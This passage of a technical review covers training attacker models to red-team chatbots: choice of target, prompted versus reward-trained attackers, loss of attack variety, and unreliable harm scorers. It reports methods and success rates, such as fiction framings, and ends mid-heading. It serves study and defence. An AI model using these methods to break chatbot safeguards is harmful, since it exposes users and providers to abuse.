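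Training also showed signs of overfitting. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 8-point difference between the two versions on held-out goals might disappear if training were repeated. Each of these two attackers was tested on the model it had trained against, so the study tests transfer to new goals much better than transfer to new targets.

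### Which target to train against

The simplest choice is to train the attacker against the chatbot under test and leave the chatbot's weights fixed. Perez and colleagues did this with Gopher, and Bullwinkel and colleagues with GPT-4.1. The attacker then learns that chatbot's own faults, but it needs a lot of replies to do so. Three passes through NVIDIA's prompts, with five attacks per prompt, would require sending the target more than half a million messages, and a company that sells access to its model might well block a customer who sent that many.

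In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) object that a fixed target also encourages narrow attacks. The attacker can keep getting rewarded for exploiting the first weakness it finds, so training does little to push it toward others.

When access to the target is a problem, researchers can train the attacker against a *stand-in*, a small open model on their own machines, and save the real target for the test. The tree-based attacker was trained only against Llama-3.2-1B, a frozen model with about a billion parameters, and then succeeded 81.5% of the time on average against 12 other models, with rates from 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B to 90% on GPT-4.1-mini. Belaire and colleagues trained against an 8-billion-parameter model. Their attacker's success rate within 30 turns was 95.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 86.5% on the 70-billion-parameter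 version and 55.0% on GPT-4o. A stand-in can therefore produce a strong attacker, but a failed attack on the real target may only mean that the two models have different weaknesses.

Researchers haven't settled how strong the training target should be. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that attacks transfer better when the training target is relatively strong, but the tree-based attacker did very well after training against a weak one. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies also used different attackers, training methods and judges.

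The remaining option is to retrain the target alongside the attacker. Whenever the attacker finds a weakness, the target learns to resist it, and the attacker has to find another. Ma and colleagues describe this as a game and train both sides towards an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender.

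Wallace and colleagues used this approach for GPT-Red, training many defenders at the same time. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. They also trained only the attacker and report that it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on, but they give no figures for that comparison.

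Training both models can stall if they are badly matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Once every attack in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and neither model learns from the success signal. They therefore trained the attacker alone first, then alternated between the two models every ten steps. Without that initial attacker training, the final defender was more vulnerable on all four safety tests.

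Joint training suits a developer who wants a more robust chatbot. The attacker's success rate is hard to interpret during training, because a fall may mean that the attacker has got worse or that the chatbot has improved. To measure the risk from a particular chatbot, the developer still has to run the finished attacker against a fixed copy of that chatbot.

### When a prompted attacker is enough

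If the target fails often, there may be no need to train an attacker. Perez and colleagues' zero-shot questions succeeded only 3.7% of the time, but they were easy to generate in large numbers and produced more than 18,000 failures. Perez and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting with a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher. When they chose its examples almost entirely from the most successful questions, 13.4% of the target's replies were offensive, nearly the same as for the 280-billion-parameter attacker trained with the strongest penalty. However, 36.1% of the small model's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% of the trained attacker's.

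Training the attacker makes a bigger difference against newer targets, which resist attacks more. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave trained and untrained attackers the same instructions and tested both on GPT-4.1. The table shows their success rates on HarmBench, with the untrained rates calculated from the reported gains.

| Attacker | Messages per attack | Prompted only | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
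| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with written reasoning | 1 | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The larger Qwen2.5 model did fairly well without training once it could hold a conversation. Its 60% result would be enough to establish that GPT-4.1 has a problem. Qwen3.5-9B was almost useless until trained, because it tended to identify the task as adversarial and censor its output.

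Removing a model's refusals does not replace training it to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B whose safety training they had undone. In conversations, it succeeded 55.0% of the time, no better than the ordinary version's 60.0%. The ordinary version already complied when told to attack, but it needed training to do so effectively.

A stronger general model narrows the gap with a trained attacker. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows roughly what the extra training added. In a prompt-injection test, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human testers with a single attack. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

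It therefore makes sense to start with a capable prompted attacker and let it see the target's replies. Training an attacker takes much more compute. Each pass through NVIDIA's data took about 15 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, even with an 8-billion-parameter attacker. Training is easier to justify when the prompted attacker has stalled, refuses the role, or succeeds too rarely to produce enough target failures to study. A few early successes are still useful, because reward training gives the attacker little to learn from until some attacks work.

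## Why trained attackers repeat themselves, and how variety is kept

Once some attacks work, reward training tends to make the attacker repeat them more and more. Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker drew offensive replies with 42.3% of its questions, but 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible", typically to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. Researchers call this narrowing *diversity collapse* or *mode collapse*.

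This repetition limits what a developer can learn from the 42.3% success rate. Even if every question without the word "invisible" had succeeded, those questions would account for only 22 of the 42.3 percentage points. At least 48% of the offensive replies therefore came from "invisible" questions, and the share was 78% if both kinds of question worked equally often. A developer could fix that one weakness, see the success rate fall sharply, and still know little about the chatbot's other faults. Scoring messages one at a time won't reveal the problem, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, because each repeated output looks good on its own.

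### Three types of message

Suppose an attacker can write only three types of message. Type A succeeds 90% of the time, B 80% and C 10%. Before training, the attacker writes A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. The average reward is

$$0.9\,p_A + 0.8\,p_B + 0.1\,p_C$$

An even split between A and B averages 0.85, while writing only A averages 0.90, the highest possible value. B exposes a flaw nearly as bad as A's, but each use of B lowers the average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same argument about language models in general, and distinguishes this problem from poor exploration. Even if B's score has been measured exactly over thousands of tries, the attacker still gets the highest average by dropping B.

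If A and B worked equally well, the objective would be indifferent between them, but training might not be. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised version of training in which

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

where $a$ is a type's reward minus the current average. With equal rewards, $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the same. B starts out three times as common, so its term is three times as large and its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, although the pull weakens in their own equation. As C disappears, the average catches up with the reward for A and B, and both advantages shrink towards zero.

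The same equation shows that the best attack may not lead at first. With the original rewards, the starting average is 0.39, so A's term is 0.10 × 0.51 = 0.051 and B's is 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123. B pulls ahead even though A works better. A short training run could therefore end with an attacker that writes mostly B.

The table shows the mix each remedy produces in this example. The novelty and earlier-attack rows use simplified versions of the published rewards, in which two messages count as identical if they have the same type and completely different otherwise.

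| Training objective | A | B | C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 39% |
| Reward only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 52% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 47% | 52% | 0.1% | 85% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.02 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 90% |
| Novelty reward, weight 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 86% |
| Reward for differing from earlier attacks, three attempts | 33% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
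| Sampling in proportion to reward | 50% | 44% | 6% | 81% |

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Perez and colleagues' KL penalty was meant to stop this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the mix that maximises the reward minus $\tau$ times the penalty:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The penalty works very well in the toy example at a weight of 0.1. But A's lead over B depends on the gap in their rewards divided by $\tau$. Their reward gap of 0.1 multiplies A's odds against B by about 2.7 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and by about 148 when $\tau$ is 0.02.

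The same paper proves that every message keeps some probability under the penalty, and concludes that the model can't collapse. That is true only in a narrow sense, since an attacker that writes A 98% of the time has collapsed in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) argues that the objective itself causes the loss of variety, regardless of the training algorithm. The formula also preserves the starting model's biases. If A and B worked equally well, B would stay three times as common at any penalty weight, so a rare attack would stay rarer than a common one that worked just as well.

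With pass-or-fail rewards and a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal attacker would write only successful messages, in the same relative proportions as the starting model does. A real model can only approximate this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training will favour whichever approximation succeeds slightly more often, even if its messages are much less varied.

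In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 attacker with different weights on the penalty for drifting from its starting model. Stronger penalties made its messages more varied but less successful, and no weight did well on both. The researchers suggest that staying close to the starting model is a handicap if that model is bad at attacking. Making the attacker's word choice more random also increased variety, but not enough.

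### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues' answer was to pay the attacker for writing something new. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \lambda_E \log p_r(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The third term is an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictability. The $B_i$ terms reward novelty. One is the negative of the message's Self-BLEU score, so it falls when the wording overlaps with earlier messages. The other penalizes similarity in meaning to everything the attacker has written so far. It compares the messages' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning.

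In the toy version, each type loses reward equal to its share of past messages. The attacker settles at 55% A and 45% B, where both are worth 0.35 after the deduction (0.9 − 0.55 and 0.8 − 0.45). C is worth only 0.1, so the attacker avoids it. If the deduction is doubled, C rises to about 8% of messages because it is new, even though it rarely works. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must tune the weights to keep novelty from dominating the reward.

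In their tests, the method produced more varied messages than ordinary reinforcement learning, with at least as many successes. But they measured variety across all the messages from the training run. An attacker could score well on that measure by writing only one kind of message for a while and then only another, even though it would be writing just one kind when training stopped.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, tested finished attackers instead. They grouped the successful messages by meaning and counted the groups. Out of 1,024 messages, the novelty-trained attacker produced about 4 distinct successful attacks, hardly more than the 3 from ordinary reinforcement learning, and its success rate was 37%, compared with 92% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The two studies also used different models and settings, so their counting methods may not fully explain why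 their results differ.

### Rewards for differing from earlier attacks

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had an attacker make several attempts at the same goal, with its previous attempts in view. From the second attempt on, part of the reward was

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

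where $p_T$ is the new attack and $p_t$ an earlier one. They multiplied this by the reward for success, whereas Hong and colleagues added their bonuses. With multiplication, a new attack that fails earns little.

In the toy example, the attacker gets 0.9 for writing A first. Repeating A would earn nothing, so the attacker writes B next, for 0.8, and then only C is left, for 0.1. The method therefore finds both good types quickly, but once they run out, it tries bad ones.

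Beutel and colleagues also gave the attacker a wide range of automatically written goals and rewarded it for staying close to an example attack for each goal. Another version removed the part of each embedding that represented the goal, so that attacks were compared only by style. They tested all of these on GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, higher scores on both diversity measures mean more varied attacks.

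| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reward training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, no reward for differing | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, reward for differing overall | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, reward for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

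The reward for differing made the attacks considerably more varied and modestly less successful. The comparison with novelty rewards is only rough, because the success rate of the attacker trained with novelty rewards had a reported spread of 42 percentage points across its three training runs.

The varied goals helped less than they appear to in the table. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies fulfilled the assigned goals, the two attackers rewarded for variety succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to trigger the general moderation scorer, whatever the goal was.

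### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, replaces the objective altogether. It learns to write each message with a probability proportional to its reward, $p_r(x) = R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible messages. In the toy example, $Z$ is 1.8, so A's share is 0.9/1.8, or 50%. B's share is nearly as large, and C's is 6%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used this approach to train an attacker. The training program reduces

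$$\big(\log Z + \log p_r(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

which is zero when the message has the right probability. Their reward combined the reply's toxicity with how natural the message was, and a separate setting controlled how sharply each one counted. These settings matter a lot. Raising the toy rewards to the tenth power, for example, would give A 76% and B 24%. Lee and colleagues found the settings hard to balance, so they added a second stage. They collected the good attacks found during training and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on them, treating all of them as equally important. This took less than 5% of the total training time.

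Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the program has to estimate $Z$ as it goes, and a bad estimate can itself cause collapse. Kwon and colleagues avoid $Z$ by comparing two messages at a time:

$$\left(\log\frac{p_r(x_1)}{p_r(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

For A and B, this is zero when A is 9/8 as common as B, for any value of $Z$. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are almost equal, since the difference may be noise from the target or the scorer. To stop the attacker from writing gibberish, the method gives no reward to a message whose least likely words are too improbable.

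The resulting attacker produced 134 distinct successful attacks out of 1,024 messages, compared with about 18 for an ordinary GFlowNet, though both succeeded more than 90% of the time. Much of the improvement came from the gibberish rule rather than the new formula. With an older rule that tied the attacker to its starting model, the new formula raised the count from 14 to 20. With the gibberish rule, the old formula reached 67 and the new one reached 108. With neither rule, both attackers exploited the scorer with gibberish and found no successful attacks.

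Sinha and colleagues propose a simpler way to reach the same proportions. They divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current group of attempts, so common outcomes lose their advantage. They tested the method on reasoning puzzles and molecule design. To use it for attackers, researchers would first have to decide which messages count as the same outcome.

### Training the defender at the same time

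In theory, joint training should also keep the attacks varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested how much variety an attacker loses under joint training. In three separate runs, a Qwen2.5-14B attacker, rewarded only for success, trained alongside a Phi-4-mini defender. The attacker had 24 updates and the defender had 12.

Tava measured *attack diversity retention*:

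$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average embedding distance between the attacks written for harmful request $b$ after $u$ updates. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original spread.

By the end of their runs, the three attackers had kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their initial spread. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from 4% to 85% in one run and from zero to 58% and 77% in the other two. Spread grew at first in two of the runs, so an early check would have missed the decline. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

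Some of the spread was lost because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the three figures to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing the results, which makes the decline look somewhat more certain than it is.

The follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause by comparing three new runs. One repeated the original set-up, one left the defender unchanged, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

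| Run | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trained too | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender unchanged | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Defender trained too, half learning rate | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Training the defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind, and especially because the first two runs had already diverged before the first defender update.

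Tava traces the narrowing to the success-only reward. In all 72 attacker updates from the earlier experiment, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, so each update rewarded a less varied group. In the new runs, attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others.

One opening phrase eventually took over, much as A does in the toy example. Late in the run with a trained defender, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for other attacks. Still, 83% to 88% of attacks used that opening by the end.

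This explanation fits the evidence, but Tava never changed the reward to test it. In the earlier runs, strategies overrepresented among successes were barely more likely than others to become more common in the next update, which counts against a simple version of the explanation.

### How measures of variety can mislead

Self-BLEU takes little compute and is still common. The main diversity score in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) is a version that compares single words. An attacker can do well on such a score by rewording the same idea. In Tava's follow-up, a similar measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its initial value in every run, while embedding spread fell by almost half in two of them.

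Embeddings can detect similar meanings in different words, but much of the similarity they measure is similarity of topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, with one embedding model, pairs of attacks making the same request with different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for pairs making different requests with the same strategy. An attacker could therefore score well for diversity by using one strategy on many topics. It can also pad its messages with irrelevant text, which Beutel and colleagues' attacker learned to do until they penalised length. The same researchers add that the novelty-trained attacker's messages looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their seemingly high diversity score.

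Strategy labels avoid some of this. *AutoPI* (2026) measures *coverage*, the share of known techniques with at least one success. One success with a technique counts as much as a thousand, so coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, and the paper compares attackers at equal sample sizes. *ASPIRE* (2026) also measures how evenly the successes are spread. One of its metrics is the Gini–Simpson index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of successes in category $k$. If 90% of successes fall in one of eleven categories and the other ten have 1% each, coverage is complete, but the index is 0.19, compared with 0.91 for an even spread.

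Attacks can be spread evenly across categories and still be repetitive within each one. Song and colleagues warn that an attacker can vary its strategies while reusing the same persona or output format. In one of Tava's original runs, for example, the mix of strategies became more balanced while attacks within each strategy grew more alike.

Kwon and colleagues' count of distinct attacks depends on how similar two messages must be to share a cluster, and it can't exceed the number of successes. Jailbreak-R1, an existing attacker that they didn't retrain for this target, produced 75 distinct attacks from about 75 successes, a success rate of 7.4%. Since nearly every success was distinct, its lower count is due to its low success rate rather than repetition.

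All these measures compare messages or the labels researchers give them, but ten different messages may expose the same fault in the target. A more informative test is whether training the target to refuse one attacker's messages also stops another attacker. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, their own attacker still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on their own attacker's messages instead, the ordinary GFlowNet's success rate fell to 0.03%. This test also needs a check that the target still answers harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything would block both attackers.

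## Deciding whether a reply is toxic or harmful

Every success rate and every count of distinct attacks given so far depends on a scorer judging individual replies correctly. Toxicity classifiers and language-model judges usually get plain refusals and obvious insults right, but they make more mistakes on the replies in between, which successful attacks often produce.

### Reading a reply without its conversation

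Chen and colleagues sent every message and every reply to the Perspective API as a separate text. If a user writes something hateful and the chatbot answers "I completely agree", the reply doesn't look toxic on its own. Leaving out this context matters a lot for ToxicBot, because the study was about how earlier turns affect later replies.

Perez and colleagues tried classifiers that don't use the preceding conversation, including Perspective, and found them inaccurate on dialogue, though they give no figures. They instead trained their own classifier on BAD and gave it the conversation so far as input. Its labels matched BAD's human labels 84.5% of the time.

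Their classifier also learned a misleading pattern from BAD. People always spoke first in those conversations, so they wrote all the odd-numbered messages, which were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the bots' even-numbered ones. The classifier therefore became more likely to flag a message just because it was odd-numbered, and at first it flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the target's replies. Perez and colleagues corrected for this by putting "Hello" before each question, which moved it to an even-numbered position. The share of flagged questions then fell by a factor of 3.5. The classifier was still biased against odd-numbered messages, but this no longer skewed the comparison between questions and replies.

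It is hard to say how often context changes a verdict. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of raters. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Raters judged nine of these toxic only with context and four only without it.

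That effect sounds small because few of the comments were toxic to begin with. Raters who didn't see the context called 11 comments toxic, raters who did called 16 toxic, and the two groups agreed on only seven of these. So for 13 of the 20 comments that either group called toxic, the label depended on which group was asked. Each group had only three raters per comment, so ordinary disagreement probably explains some of these cases.

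Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. About 95% kept the same yes-or-no label when raters saw the context. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%, so context more often made a comment seem milder than worse, the opposite of the Wikipedia result. A researcher therefore can't correct for missing context by moving the threshold up or down.

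Perspective made larger errors on the comments that depended most on context, but those errors shrank when Xenos and colleagues put the previous comment in front of the one being scored. Adding the previous comment made no visible difference over the whole dataset, because such context-dependent comments were rare. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the context and found no evidence that any helped.

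Both studies used randomly chosen comments, most of them harmless. An attacker model searches for conversations that go wrong, so replies whose toxicity depends on context could be much more common in its results. Joining the messages is also a poor solution in red-teaming, because Perspective would give the combined text a single score, and a toxic message from the attacker could make a harmless reply look toxic.

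### Unclear definitions and uneven errors

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion. In their survey of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues question whether toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They also found that the instructions to Jigsaw's raters didn't match the definition, because raters could call a comment toxic if it met either condition.

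Of the 241 papers, 18 criticise the service and 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers. The remaining 140 use it as a measuring instrument: 50 in social science, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate language models. Some of these researchers wanted to measure something other than toxicity, such as hate speech or political incivility. Perspective can be very bad at that. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score for incivility was 0.33 at any threshold. (F1 takes account of both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.)

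Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. BlenderBot's short replies would usually fit within that limit, but a current assistant often writes several paragraphs, and Perspective would miss anything offensive after the first few sentences.

Perspective makes more errors for some groups and languages than for others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies found that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, yet misses some hate against marginalised groups. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, a chatbot could use the Hindi word and still pass.

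This may have affected what ToxicBuddy learned. Many of the messages that worked for Si and colleagues mentioned race or gender, and a reply to such a message is likely to mention the same group. Perspective may have flagged some of those replies just because they named the group. Having people label a sample of the flagged replies would show how often this happened.

### Changing scores and the end of the service

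Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without announcing it, so the same text could get different scores at different times. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old text. When RealToxicityPrompts was first scored, by September 2020, 21,744 of its prompts counted as toxic. By February 2023, 11,676 did, a fall of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%.

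Retraining can improve a classifier, and some of the old scores were probably too high, but comparing scores from different versions can be misleading. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, scored each model's output when it added the model and kept that score. When HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models. The measured share of toxic text changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. Its share had fallen only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but it passed many models because their scores were close together.

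Comparisons of methods for making models less toxic had the same problem. Researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and scored only their own method with the current version of Perspective. Since rescoring usually lowered the numbers, this could make a new method look better than it was. One method's worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same text was rescored within months of publication. Comparisons between ToxicBuddy and ToxicBot carry a similar risk, since the two studies appeared a year apart and may have used different versions of Perspective.

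Pozzobon and colleagues could discover all this only because the service was still running. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity service, and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to check an old score by sending the text again.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare new classifiers with these scores, but they can't use the archive to score new replies. Anyone who repeats the ToxicBot experiment next year will need a different scorer, and won't know how much of any difference in the results is due to the new scorer.

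The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its faults. Detoxify, a free classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects the definition of toxicity used there. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can be downloaded, so researchers can keep using the same version. Both also take a written policy as input, which lets researchers choose their own definition of harm, but their results are comparable only if they publish that policy too.

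### Eight scorers, 1,040 replies

A language model acting as judge can read the whole exchange and apply whatever definition of harm it is given, but researchers still have to supply that definition. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition and five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the scorer.

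Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of scorer matters. They used GCG, an automated attack, on two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies and found 48 successes. They then ran eight scorers on the same replies: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different judging prompts.

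All eight scorers rejected 918 replies and accepted 10, so they were unanimous 89% of the time, mostly because the models had refused. But they split on the other 112 replies, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

The table shows the four scorers for which Wan and colleagues give exact errors, with the totals calculated from them.

| Scorer | Replies flagged | Human-labelled successes found, out of 48 | Other replies flagged |
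|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6% of replies, fairly close to the human figure of 4.6%. But by the human labels, more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong and it missed most of the successful attacks. The overall rates were similar because the false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. A realistic success rate is therefore weak evidence that a scorer works, and anyone using the flagged replies to repair the chatbot would be relying mainly on mislabeled examples.

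Many of the errors had simple causes. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for things like fake news. It also classifies the reply without the request. It wrongly flagged 34 replies from Llama-3, and 32 of those were refusals, most of which mentioned bombs or weapons.

Such errors can change which model looks safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). With OpenAI Moderation, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama-3 look clearly less safe. With the HarmBench classifier, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama-3 look safer, although that difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons.

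Other disagreements were about what harm means. In reply to a request for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. The story did what the request asked, but nobody was likely to believe it. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as a joke. Wan and colleagues count instructions for a weapon as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but fake news only if it is believable.

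The same judgments can also give different success rates, depending on the cutoff. One of the GPT-4o judges scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

The choice of scorer mattered much less when the difference between attacks was large. Wan and colleagues also tried a second attack, which disables a model's refusals from the inside, and by all eight scorers' measures it was far more effective than GCG. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the scorer, so its exact size was uncertain.

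One person assigned all the human labels, so another labeller might have chosen a different 48. The scorers' disagreement with each other doesn't depend on those labels.

### Judges on the difficult replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The replies came from four open models, which were attacked in five ways with 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

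The judges did little better than guessing. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance is 50%.

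Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost completely but were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%.

The replies behind these results were unusually hard to judge. To save labour, the researchers labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The human labels marked 5,205 of the remaining replies as harmless and 1,437 as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as the harmful share.) The study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because the replies it didn't flag were not labelled.

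Simple text-matching rules can do even worse than these judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested garak, the open-source scanner from which NVIDIA's researchers took their attack goals. It compared garak's default scorers, which mostly look for fixed patterns, with Grok-4.1 as judge. Both scored the same set of about 23,000 replies from three models.

The default scorers and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Erez and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 check the replies in the 22 categories. The default scorers agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 did so 89% of the time.

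Results varied widely by category. The default scorers matched GPT-5.2 only 20.7% of the time on malware and 2% of the time on misleading claims, but they beat Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. When Erez and colleagues replaced the default scorers one category at a time, accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and then fell slightly. Fixed patterns can work well when success means that a reply contains particular text.

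The 89% figure may overstate Grok-4.1's accuracy, because GPT-5.2 is also a language model and might share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes. The first author labelled 200 replies to check GPT-5.2 and agreed with it on 93%. Most of the disagreements were replies that GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted as successes. The check included only about eight replies from each category, too few to estimate GPT-5.2's accuracy well in any one category.

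### Why some studies find high agreement

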